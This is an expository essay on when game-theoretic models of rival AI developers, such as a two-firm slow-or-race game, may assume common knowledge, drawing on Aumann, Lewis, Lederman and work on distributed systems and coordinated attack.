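# When game-theoretic models of AI developers and AI agents may assume common knowledge

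## What is common knowledge, and what do models of AI actors assume is commonly known?

Common knowledge is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Standard game-theoretic models assume that the players have common knowledge of many things, including the game itself and each other's rationality. Researchers now use such models, with the same assumption, to study when companies building advanced AI will race each other and when they will hold back.

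Common knowledge matters here because developers may want to hold back only if their rivals do too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would call for a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Each man's choice depends on what he expects the other to do, and the other is in the same position.

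### Orders of knowledge

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each act as a single decision-maker. Alder's board has pledged to slow down Alder's next training run. It has told nobody outside the company and can revoke the pledge at any time. An employee then leaks the board's minutes to Birch. Both developers now know of the pledge, but Alder does not know that Birch knows.

The two companies have mutual knowledge of order 1, which means that everyone knows the fact. Mutual knowledge of order 2 means that everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and mutual knowledge of order n repeats "everyone knows that" n times. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every finite order. Suppose Alder now discovers the leak, and Birch does not notice. The pledge becomes mutual knowledge of order 2, but not of order 3, because Birch does not know that Alder knows that Birch knows.

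*Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) discusses a series of classroom cases from the philosopher Dan Greco. In the first, a professor whispers to each student that she grew up in Maine and that she is telling nobody else. In the next, she whispers to each student that she has told everyone, but that only this student knows she has told everyone. Each further case adds one order of mutual knowledge, but however many cases are added, something still seems to be missing that an announcement to the whole class would supply.

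Common knowledge should be distinguished from common belief and public information. Common belief has the same structure as common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows", so it can be false. For example, Alder and Birch could commonly believe that a pledge is legally enforceable, and a court could then find that it never was. Economists often write "common knowledge" for both. Public information, an everyday notion, is a fact that is openly available to all. Lederman illustrates it with two examples from the philosopher Jane Heal. If two diners hear a quarrel break out at the next table and one grimaces at the other, the quarrel is out in the open. If one of them drops a piece of potato and the other tactfully pretends not to have seen, both know about the potato, but it is not out in the open. Public information and common knowledge may differ, though many authors treat them as the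 same or nearly the same. A safety policy on a company's website is openly available, but that doesn't guarantee that each rival has read it or knows that the others have.

### Reading common knowledge off a set of states

Long strings of "knows that" are hard to follow, so it is easier to list the possible states of the world and record which ones each developer cannot tell apart. Four states are enough for the leaked pledge.

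| State | What has happened | Alder cannot tell it from | Birch cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pledge | – | 2 |
| 2 | Pledge, no leak | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Pledge, leaked to Birch | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Pledge, leaked, and Alder has discovered the leak | – | 3 |

A developer knows a fact in a given state if the fact is true in that state and in every other state the developer cannot distinguish from it. In state 3, Alder cannot rule out state 2, but there is a pledge in both states, so Alder knows of the pledge. In the same state, Birch cannot rule out state 4, where there is also a pledge, so Birch knows of it too.

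A fact is common knowledge in a state exactly when it holds in every state reachable by a chain of links, where each link leads to a state that Alder or Birch cannot rule out. In state 4, Birch cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, Alder cannot rule out state 2, and in state 2, Birch cannot rule out state 1, where there is no pledge. The pledge is therefore not common knowledge in any of the four states. Mutual knowledge of the pledge first fails at the order equal to the number of links in the shortest chain to state 1, which is order 2 in state 3 and order 3 in state 4.

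Now suppose that whenever Alder makes a pledge, it reads the pledge out at a meeting that Birch attends. The only change to the table is that Birch can tell state 1 from state 2. The chain from state 4 still runs to states 3 and 2, but now stops there. There is a pledge in all three states, so the pledge has become common knowledge. In states 3 and 4 Birch had already read the minutes, so neither company learned anything new about the pledge itself from the announcement.

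The game theorist Aumann introduced this method in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) and proved that it matches the endless list of "knows that" sentences. He used it to show that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Mutual knowledge is too weak to guarantee this. In Aumann's four-state example, each person knows the other's probability, but the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3.

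The philosopher David Lewis had given a definition earlier, in his book *Convention* (1969), and by another route. As Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets it out, Lewis asks for a state of affairs that meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that it holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it indicates to everyone the fact in question. Alder's announcement at the meeting is a good candidate. Anyone in the room has reason to believe that it took place and that the others heard it, and from there the higher orders follow one by one. They are orders of reason to believe, though, and Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, since nothing ensures that the belief is knowledge or even true. (Lewis and Aumann get the credit for the founding definitions, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*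 (2001) traces the first mathematical analysis to a 1967 report by Morris Friedell.)

Lewis's version also requires that the people involved have reason to think they share background information and standards of inference. If Alder means its announcement as a commitment but Birch hears it as publicity, the announcement gives them no common reason to believe that Alder will slow down, even though both were in the room.

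### The two-developer game

Alder and Birch must each choose between slowing down and racing, so what they know about each other matters. The payoffs are as follows, with Alder's first.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Alder races | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both developers slow down, each gets a payoff of 1. A developer that slows down alone falls behind and gets −2. A developer that races gets 0 whatever its rival does. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) uses the same payoffs for a game with two abstract actions.

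Let q be the probability Alder assigns to Birch slowing. Alder's expected payoff is q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2 from slowing and 0 from racing, so slowing is worthwhile when q is at least 2/3. This value, 2/3, is the game's action threshold, the lowest probability of the rival slowing at which it makes sense to slow. The threshold is the same for Birch.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. It is an equilibrium for both developers to slow, since one that switched to racing would drop from 1 to 0. It is also an equilibrium for both to race, since one that switched to slowing would drop from 0 to −2. (In a third equilibrium, each randomises and slows with probability 2/3, but a developer that came to expect even slightly more or less slowing from the other would no longer be willing to randomise.) Whether a developer slows or races depends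 on what it expects the other to do, and common knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality does not settle that. Both actions are rationalisable, meaning that a rational player could take either while certain that rationality is common belief.

In state 3, Birch has read the minutes and Alder is unaware of it. If Birch would race had it heard nothing, and Alder puts the chance of a leak below 2/3, then Alder also puts the chance that Birch slows below 2/3. Alder therefore revokes the pledge and races. Birch can work this out, so it races as well unless it thinks Alder has probably discovered the leak. When both race, they do so even though both know of the pledge.

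An announcement would remove that obstacle, but it would still be an equilibrium for both developers to race, because Alder could change its mind. If Alder instead made an irrevocable pledge, Birch would only have to know of it to be certain that Alder would slow, and Birch's best reply would be to slow too. How many orders of knowledge the developers need therefore depends on the kind of commitment they are assumed to know about.

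It also depends on the payoffs. Suppose the payoff from racing against a rival that has slowed were 2 instead of 0, because the racer captured the market. Racing would then beat slowing whatever the rival did, so Alder's beliefs about Birch would not affect its choice. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the game in the table is a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. Commitments or penalties could make beliefs matter again by changing the payoffs. For example, a fine of 2 for racing against a rival that has slowed would restore the original table and its threshold of 2/3.

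It is disputed whether AI development is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, and the answer may vary with the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on classic games, treats capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. In other models, the answer depends on how great the danger is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if players are restricted to always playing safe or always playing unsafe, the only equilibrium is for all of them to play unsafe when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 0.515, and for all of them to play safe when it is above about 0.921. Between those values, both are equilibria.

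Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find similar bands for two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner gets everything, there is little technological uncertainty, and a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. By their formulas, racing is the only stable outcome until the states rate the catastrophe as about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Between those figures, in what they call the Trust world, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and this is where each state's knowledge about the other matters.

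### Four things that models take as common knowledge

Models of AI actors usually treat four things as common knowledge: the payoffs and rules of the game, the players' rationality, their safety commitments, and who can observe what. Modellers often do not list these assumptions, so readers have to infer them from the set-up.

The easiest common-knowledge assumptions to spot are those about payoffs and rules. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms know the formulas for profits and risk, and each knows that the other knows them. Roussel and colleagues likewise treat the harm from losing control as an objective number. They list this as a limitation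 and expect that their results would change if each state had its own belief about the harm and limited access to the other's belief.

Some models explicitly assume that rationality is common knowledge. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh first assume common knowledge that the firms are rational, and show that competing firms then develop the technology only up to a definite point. A firm that stops there expects its rival to see that it has stopped and, being rational, to stop too. Later, they let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops.

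Models usually represent commitments as strategies. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its own while the other's stays fixed, and this is usually read as assuming that each firm knows the other's strategy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a strategy covers every situation that could arise. For example, one part of a strategy could be to pause when the firm is level with its rival and both are slightly ahead of safety. A real company has to infer its rival's strategy from policy documents, speeches or leaked minutes.

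Who can observe what is the easiest of the four to overlook, because even a model about hidden information can assume that it is commonly known. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises three versions of an early race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In each version, they all know which version they are in. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time until deployment. This delay makes restraint harder to sustain, and both firms know how long it is. Similarly, in the table of four states, Birch may not know what Alder knows, but it knows which states Alder can tell apart. Aumann noticed this assumption in his own framework and thought it added no restriction, because a full description of a state already includes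 how information reaches each person.

All four assumptions are idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that modellers adopt to simplify a model or isolate one factor. For example, physicists who treat the Earth as a point mass can calculate its orbit very well but not its tides. Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to point masses, and regards it as a technical convenience that gives right predictions in some cases and wrong ones in others.

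It is unclear whether any AI developer has common knowledge of any of the four, and some philosophers, including Lederman, doubt that anyone ever has it. This alone is not an objection to a model that assumes common knowledge, since the assumption may be a harmless simplification. It is a problem if the assumption produces the model's result. In the two-developer game, the assumption is harmless if Alder and Birch would still end up on the same side of 2/3 when they know only as much about each other as real companies do.

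## How does idealising several agents differ from idealising one?

A single-agent idealisation is a simplifying assumption about one agent's own reasoning, such as that Alder reasons flawlessly. That assumption would make sense even if Alder had no rivals. A multi-agent idealisation is a simplifying assumption about what agents know of one another, such as that Birch knows Alder reasons flawlessly. Models of games usually contain both, and modellers who intend to idealise only each agent's reasoning often end up idealising the agents' knowledge of each other too.

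### Idealising one agent

In the table of states for the leaked pledge, a developer knows a fact if it is true in every state the developer cannot rule out. *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions* (Moscati, 2007) lists some consequences of this rule. Logical truths hold in every state, so the agent knows all of them. The agent also knows everything that follows from what it knows, so anyone who knows the axioms of a mathematical system knows all its theorems. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Models with probabilities also require the agent's probabilities to be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. These models usually require the agent to update by conditionalisation, which means dropping the states it has ruled out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

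Agents in these models also have positive introspection, meaning that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it, and negative introspection, meaning that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. Both properties hold in the table because each developer's states fall into separate groups, and the developer cannot tell apart states in the same group.

Real agents often know something without knowing that they know it. Suppose Alder can estimate its lead over Birch only to within a month. If the lead is six months, Alder cannot rule out five or seven, so it knows the lead is at least five. If the lead were five months, Alder could not rule out four, so it would not know the lead was at least five. Since Alder cannot rule out a lead of five when the lead is six, it does not know that it knows. Lederman gives an everyday example in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal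 Introspection*, which is that most people don't know at what odds they would bet on an election. Finding out takes effort, so it can be rational to remain unsure of one's own probabilities.

In *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, Yap (2014) defends such assumptions as ordinary scientific idealisations, which suit the study of some phenomena and not others. On that view, assuming that Alder has worked out every consequence of its evidence may do little harm in a model of whether it slows down, but would make a model of how its researchers make discoveries useless.

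### Being rational and being certain that others are

In standard decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. In the two-developer game, Alder should therefore slow if it assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to Birch slowing. The rule does not determine what probability Alder should assign.

That probability can depend on whether Alder thinks Birch is rational. Suppose for a moment that Birch, but not Alder, would get 2 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that has slowed. Birch then does better by racing whatever Alder does. If a rational Alder knows this and is certain that Birch is rational, it expects Birch to race, so it races too. But if an equally rational Alder thinks there is a 3/4 chance that Birch's board will slow on principle, even though Birch would do better by racing, then Alder expects 3 × 3/4 − 2 = 1/4 from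 slowing, and should slow.

Lederman argues that decision theory gives no grounds for requiring Alder to be certain of Birch's rationality. A rational agent must be certain of logical truths, because the axioms of probability give them probability 1, but it need not be certain of contingent facts such as the laws of physics. Birch's rationality is also contingent, since any particular agent could have failed to be rational. If rationality doesn't require Alder to be certain that Birch is rational, it doesn't require the two to have common knowledge of it either.

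On an older view, often credited to John Nash, players are rational only if their actions together form an equilibrium. Lederman objects that this would make one player's rationality depend on what the others happen to do. If Alder slows on good evidence that Birch will slow, and Birch races, Alder has been unlucky but not irrational. Other game theorists, including John Harsanyi and Ken Binmore, complain that decision theorists ignore how reasoning about a game can shape a player's expectations. Lederman accepts that such reasoning might help a player who has no definite probabilities for what others will do, but sees no reason to study it only among players with common knowledge of rationality.

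The argument implies that Alder needs evidence that Birch is rational. It does not show that Alder should doubt this, and Alder may have excellent evidence for it. A modeller can defend logical omniscience as part of an ideal of good reasoning, but common knowledge of rationality also depends on facts about what Birch is like, what Alder has learned about Birch, what Birch has learned about that, and so on.

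### The coordinated attack theorem

Coordinated attack is a standard story in which assumptions about what agents know of each other determine the result. Two generals, North and South, command divisions on separate hilltops above an enemy. If both attack, they win. If one attacks alone, it suffers a catastrophic defeat. Attacking therefore resembles slowing in the two-developer game. Lederman's version of the theorem has three assumptions:

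1. A general who attacks believes that the other general will attack. (This is what rationality amounts to in the story.)
2. A general who attacks believes that he himself is attacking.
3. The generals have common belief that assumptions 1 and 2 hold for both of them.

The conclusion is that if both generals attack, they have common belief that both attack.

To see why, suppose that both attack. North believes that South is attacking, by assumption 1, and that North is attacking, by assumption 2. Putting these together, North believes that both are attacking. South believes the same, so they have mutual belief of order 1 in the joint attack.

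By assumption 3, each general also believes that assumptions 1 and 2 hold, and so believes that if both attack, both believe that both attack. Since each already believes that both attack, each also believes that both believe it, which is mutual belief of order 2. Each further order of belief in assumptions 1 and 2 adds an order of belief in the attack, and assumption 3 provides every order.

A similar argument works for Alder and Birch, with probabilities instead of outright belief. Suppose that both slow, that each is certain of its own action, and that they are commonly certain that neither slows unless it gives the other at least a 2/3 chance of slowing. Then each gives a probability of at least 2/3 to both slowing, a probability of at least 2/3 to both giving it that probability, and so on without end.

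The theorem leads to a paradox if the generals can communicate only through a messenger who might not get through. They then never reach common belief, so they never attack, even after seventeen messages. Lederman finds this absurd and proposes giving up the assumption that the generals have common belief in their rationality.

### Finitely many orders are not enough

Lederman uses a model with six possible worlds, numbered here from 1 to 6, to show that the theorem fails without that assumption.

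| World | Who attacks | North cannot rule out | South cannot rule out | Are both rational, and to what order do they mutually believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 1 | 1, 2 | Yes, order 2 |
| 2 | Both | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | Yes, order 1 |
| 3 | Both | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | Yes, but no mutual belief |
| 4 | Both | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | No, North is irrational |
| 5 | North only | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | No, North is irrational |
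| 6 | Neither | 6 | 5, 6 | Yes, but no mutual belief |

In world 4, North attacks but cannot rule out world 5, where South does not attack. North therefore attacks without believing that South will, which is irrational by assumption 1. In world 3, both generals are rational, since each believes that both are attacking. But South cannot rule out world 4, and so does not believe that North is rational.

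In world 1, both generals attack, both are rational, and they have mutual belief of order 2 that both are rational. World 4, where North is irrational, is three links from world 1, so mutual belief in rationality fails at order 3. World 5, where South does not attack, is four links from world 1, so mutual belief in the joint attack fails at order 4. The generals therefore attack rationally without common belief that they will. Lederman extends the model by inserting more worlds like 2 and 3. This can give the generals any finite number of orders of mutual belief in their rationality, and the theorem's conclusion still does not follow.

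Lederman suggests imagining two generals who have never met. Each takes seriously the possibility that the other is a fanatic who would attack regardless. Each then sends the other a note promising to attack only if he believes the other will. After the notes, the doubt remains, but at a higher order. In the two-developer game, the fanatic corresponds to a developer that would slow on principle, whatever its rival did. Rational developers could both slow because of a remote doubt about whether such a developer exists, even if both know that neither is one.

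One could revive the paradox by stipulating that the generals have common belief in their rationality. Lederman replies that the result would no longer be paradoxical, because the intuition that attacking makes sense is about people, who may lack that common belief. This seems right, but the model shows only that rational generals can attack. The generals are just as rational in a different model where nobody attacks in any world. Dropping common belief in rationality therefore removes an obstacle to cooperation but does not explain why cooperation happens.

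### How assumptions become common knowledge inside a model

To build the six-world model, Lederman had to let North be irrational in two of the worlds. Modellers more often require the players to be rational in every state. *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman's Oxford thesis, explains why this makes the players' rationality common knowledge, although the modeller may only have meant that they are in fact rational. An assumption that holds in every state also holds in every state that a player cannot rule out, so every player knows it. That is true in every state too, so every player knows that every player knows it, and the same step can be repeated forever.

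This changes the result in the six-world model. If a modeller deletes worlds 4 and 5 because North is irrational there, no chain leads out of worlds 1, 2 and 3. Both generals attack in all three, so the attack becomes common belief, as the theorem requires.

Single-agent idealisations become common knowledge in the same way. In the proof of the theorem, North combined a belief about South with a belief about North. The proof requires common belief that both generals combine their beliefs like this, and Lederman notes that denying this common belief would also block the conclusion. A modeller can avoid such unintended assumptions with a "pointed" model, which marks one state as the actual one, and require the players to be rational only in that state.

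Moscati defends Aumann's view that common knowledge of which states each agent can tell apart is part of the framework, not an extra assumption. In the leaked-pledge table, "Birch knows of the pledge" is the set of states 3 and 4. Alder knows this in state 4 because it can rule out every other state, so we don't need to assume that Alder has also studied Birch's column. Moscati's defence depends on treating "knowledge" in the model as a formal notion that differs from ordinary knowledge. This answers the objection that the mathematics has a hidden premise, but anyone who applies the result to real companies still has to show that the formal notion fits what those companies know.

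### What Nash equilibrium and rationalisability require

Game theorists long described Nash equilibrium as depending on common knowledge. Aumann wrote in 1987 that the analysis would be incoherent unless the model was common knowledge. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger withdrew that claim and proved that much less than common knowledge is often enough. Their results concern both players' actions and their conjectures, the probabilities they assign to what others will do. The table compares their conditions with those for rationalisability.

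| Prediction | Payoffs | Rationality | Actions or conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions form a Nash equilibrium | Each player knows its own | Players are rational, but need not know that others are | Each player knows the others' actions |
| Conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, two players | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge of conjectures |
| Conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, three or more players | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge | Common knowledge of conjectures, and a common prior |
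| Actions are rationalisable | Common belief | Common belief | No condition |

A Nash equilibrium requires only that each player make a best reply to the other's action. Alder and Birch meet this condition if both are rational and each knows what the other will do. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players know each other's actions and are in equilibrium, even though one assigns probability 1/2 to the other being irrational.

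The two-player result for conjectures takes one more step. If Birch knows Alder's payoffs, Alder's conjecture and that Alder is rational, Birch can give positive probability only to actions that are best for Alder given that conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium. For example, suppose it were mutual knowledge that Alder gives Birch a 3/4 chance of slowing. Birch would know that slowing is Alder's best action, and so would be certain that Alder will slow. Alder would know that Birch is certain of this, and so would be certain that Birch will slow, which contradicts the 3/4. In the two-developer game, only probabilities of 0, 2/3 and 1 avoid a contradiction. An equilibrium in conjectures does not guarantee coordination, because at 2/3 each developer is indifferent and one might slow while the other races.

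With a third player, two players can hold different conjectures about the third. Even if their conjectures agree, a player may expect the other two players' actions to be correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this correlation with a game in which two players each show heads or tails, one winning if the coins match and the other if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a safe payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which gives him 3 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. In the game's only equilibrium, the first two players randomise evenly and independently, so the bet has an expected payoff of 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. In the example, Matt instead thinks that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that they match with probability 3/4. He therefore expects 2.25 from the bet and takes it. The players' conjectures do not form an equilibrium, even though the players have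 a common prior and common knowledge that all are rational, and can have mutual knowledge of their conjectures to any finite order.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. Even low orders of knowledge are not always easy to get. Knowing a rival's conjecture means knowing what it thinks, which can be harder than knowing what it does. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the seller's conjecture about her because she knows the sales statistics behind it, but they say they don't want to make too much of this example.

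Rationalisability doesn't require anything of the players' actual conjectures, but it does require every order of belief in rationality: each player believes the others are rational, believes that they believe this of each other, and so on without end. How much this demanding assumption rules out depends on the game. It rules out slowing for both developers in the version where Birch gains 2 from racing against a slower rival, but it rules out nothing in the original two-developer game.

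### The agreement theorem

Assumptions that seem mild for one agent can become strong once they are common knowledge. Aumann's agreement theorem, for example, shows that if people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal.

The proof starts with all the states that a chain of links can reach from the actual one. Alder's information divides them into groups, and Alder cannot tell apart the states within a group. Because Alder's probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group. The event's prior probability across all the reachable states is a weighted average of the probabilities in the groups, so it equals Alder's probability. By the same argument, it equals Birch's. Alder and Birch have the same prior, so their probabilities must be equal.

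Aumann gives the example of two people who regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely and each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimates to 1/2.

But scientists can disagree openly for decades, and jurors after a long trial, without seeming irrational. Some economists conclude that people do not share priors. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that this does not follow, because the proof also assumes common knowledge of four things: which prior the agents share, that each updates by conditionalisation, that each has positive introspection, and that each updates only on truths. Lederman relaxes each of these assumptions in turn and finds examples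 in which agents disagree even though they are rational and have the same prior in the actual state.

In one of Lederman's examples, with the characters renamed Alder and Birch, there are six states, all equally likely under the shared prior. Alder can tell only whether the actual state is among states 1 to 3 or states 4 to 6. Birch can tell only whether it is among states 1 and 2 or states 3 to 6. A planned training run is dangerous in states 1 and 6. Alder therefore always puts the chance of danger at 1/3. In states 1 and 2, Birch puts it at 1/2. In states 3 to 6, Birch should put it at 1/4 but would mistakenly say 1/2 again.

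Suppose the actual state is 1. Alder and Birch have the same prior and have both updated correctly, and it is common knowledge that their probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. They can disagree because Alder cannot rule out state 3, where Birch would have made the mistake. If Birch updated correctly in every state, Alder would no longer know Birch's probability, and the theorem would not apply. As with the irrational general in world 4, an error that would occur only in a state other than the actual one changes what is possible for agents who have made no errors.

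Aumann made a similar point in 1976. He noted Harsanyi's view that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but suggested that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Robin Hanson takes a firmer line in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, making the rationality of disagreement depend on whether priors are shared. Lederman's examples show that a shared prior is not enough to rule out disagreement. In one, two people have common knowledge that they share a prior but not of which prior it is, and they settle on probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. Lederman argues that even rational people could be in this position, because the right prior may depend on physical facts they don't know.

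Collins, in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, traces the problem to the priors. Rational people can have false beliefs, and each of us can suspect others of errors that we cannot coherently attribute to ourselves at the time. Suppose one person considers three worlds equally likely, and another has ruled out the third, perhaps wrongly. The first person gives the first world a probability of 1/3, the second gives it 1/2, and both probabilities can be common belief. A theorem for common belief exists, but Collins's version requires each person to have given zero prior probability to every situation in which either would be mistaken. Collins finds that implausible, since neither person has a reason to rule out the other's mistakes in advance.

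*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* shows that people with a common prior can also agree to disagree if they interpret the same words differently. For example, two developers who apply different standards for "safe" could have common belief that they disagree about whether a model is safe.

Such results can fail when introspection fails, even if everything else is common belief. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives an example with three equally likely states. Player A chooses up in the first and third states and down in the second. Player B recognises the second state when it occurs, but in the first and third states B thinks the state could be either the actual one or the second. B gets 3 for choosing left against down, 2 for choosing right against up, and nothing otherwise. In the first and third states, B considers up and down equally likely, so B expects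 1.5 from left and 1 from right. B therefore chooses left in every state and averages 1. Always choosing right would average 4/3, because A chooses up in two states out of three.

The player makes this mistake because negative introspection fails. In the first state, the player never reasons, "If this were the second state, I would know it." Aumann's 1987 theorem rules out this pattern of play when the players have full introspection, a common prior, and common knowledge of the game and of rationality. A model's result can therefore also come from an idealisation of a single agent, and a modeller who relaxes only what the players know about each other may miss this.

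## Can real developers or AI agents have common knowledge at all?

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that nobody outside a model ever has common knowledge. They point to the limits of finite minds, messages that arrive late or not at all, small differences in what people perceive, and the fact that nobody is ever completely certain. If they are right, every model that assumes common knowledge among real developers assumes something false.

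### Finite minds

If Alder's pledge is common knowledge, Alder and Birch know infinitely many facts about what they know. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark objected that this would take an infinitely large mind. But people easily know infinitely many facts about other subjects. Lederman's journal article *Uncommon Knowledge* (not the thesis of the same title) points out that anyone who knows there are no unicorns also knows, for every number n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns.

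Another definition of common knowledge states the single fact from which the endless list follows. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows the fact and knows that it is common knowledge. This definition is circular, but it implies every order. If the pledge is common knowledge, both developers know of the pledge, which is order 1. They also know that it is common knowledge, so they know what follows from that, including that both know of the pledge. This is order 2, and repeating the step gives order 3 and every higher order.

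Common knowledge has what logicians call a fixed-point definition. Let E stand for "everyone knows that". *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes common knowledge of a fact F as the largest set of states X that equals E(F and X). (It has to be the largest because the empty set always fits too.) In the table for the leaked pledge, we can find X by starting with the three states that contain a pledge, 2, 3 and 4, and striking out any state that a developer cannot tell from one already excluded. Birch cannot tell state 2 from state 1, so state 2 goes. Alder cannot tell 3 from 2, so 3 goes, and Birch cannot tell 4 from 3, so 4 goes as well, which leaves X empty. If Alder announces the pledge at a meeting, Birch can tell 2 from 1, and all three states stay.

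The infinite levels of knowledge that common knowledge requires are even less of an obstacle for computers, which have finitely many internal states. Fagin and colleagues cite a proof that in any system of such machines, mutual knowledge of some finite order amounts to common knowledge. In the four-state table, order 3 is enough, because no state is more than three links from any other. In a realistic system, the order may be too high for the machines to count to, and they may be unable to attain that mutual knowledge for other reasons.

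Thomason's *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning* (2021) identifies a harder version of the objection. A single proof can cover infinitely many cases, as when it shows that there is a prime larger than any given number, but each order of knowledge about an announcement may need new evidence. If Ann tells Bob that she will be at home this afternoon, she knows that he knows only if she can assume he heard her. He knows that she knows this only if he can assume she noticed that he heard, and so on. Thomason's answer is that people reason by default. Unless something seems abnormal, each person supposes that the others suppose the same things, and this one rule covers every order. Because a default can be wrong, this reasoning gives people common belief rather than common knowledge.

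### Messages that get lost or arrive late

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no exchange of messages can guarantee that the generals in the coordinated attack story attack together, because their messenger might not get through. Suppose some plan did guarantee it, and consider the case in which the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have been delivered, because otherwise the second general would never have heard of the attack. The sender of the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had been lost. The plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, so the other general would also attack without that message. The generals would then attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the number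 was the smallest.

They show more generally that if messages could stop getting through at any time, no fact can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. Each delivered message adds at most one order of knowledge.

Even guaranteed delivery may not create common knowledge. Suppose Alder and Birch have negotiated an agreement to slow down, which takes effect when Alder adds the last signature. A computer system then sends Birch a notice. The notice always arrives, but it can take up to ten minutes, and it does not include the time of signing.

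Ten minutes after signing, Alder knows that Birch knows. But the notice may have only just reached Birch, who can't rule out that it came instantly, in which case Alder would not yet be sure it had arrived. So Alder must wait another ten minutes to know that Birch knows that Alder knows that Birch knows. After an hour they have completed six rounds, and they never complete all the rounds that common knowledge requires. The same argument would apply if the notice took at most a nanosecond.

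New common knowledge has to reach everyone at the same instant. By the fixed-point definition, whenever a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, and nobody can know this before it is true. Alder and Birch cannot gain this knowledge at the same instant if they are unsure how long the notice took. If Alder put the time of signing in the notice and both companies used the same clock, the agreement would become common knowledge exactly ten minutes after the signing, even if the notice arrived sooner.

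Taken literally, the definition of common knowledge excludes many ordinary interactions. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) observe in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that varying internet delays prevent anything said in a video meeting from becoming common knowledge. A handshake doesn't create common knowledge either, because the two people's brains take slightly different and uncertain times to register it.

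Some computer systems can have common knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that if several processors get all their knowledge from one shared memory, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge among them. The same would be true of AI agents that worked entirely from a single shared record, but not of agents that also had private records or copied the shared one at different times.

### When does a delay matter?

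Fagin and colleagues point out that whether a fact becomes common knowledge depends on how finely a model divides time. If a model measures time in days, two notices that arrive ten minutes apart are treated as simultaneous. They test whether such a coarse model is good enough by specifying what the agents are supposed to do and checking that the agents would also do it in a finer model.

They apply the test to a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, who can see each other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows whether they are muddy. If three are muddy, those three answer yes to the third question. The usual solution assumes that the children hear their father at the same instant, so that his announcement becomes common knowledge. In a finer model, each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds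 to process what he says, and the announcement doesn't become common knowledge. But each child can still answer no once for each muddy face they see, and yes after that, and these answers are correct. The coarse model is therefore adequate, unless the children also have to answer at exactly the same instant.

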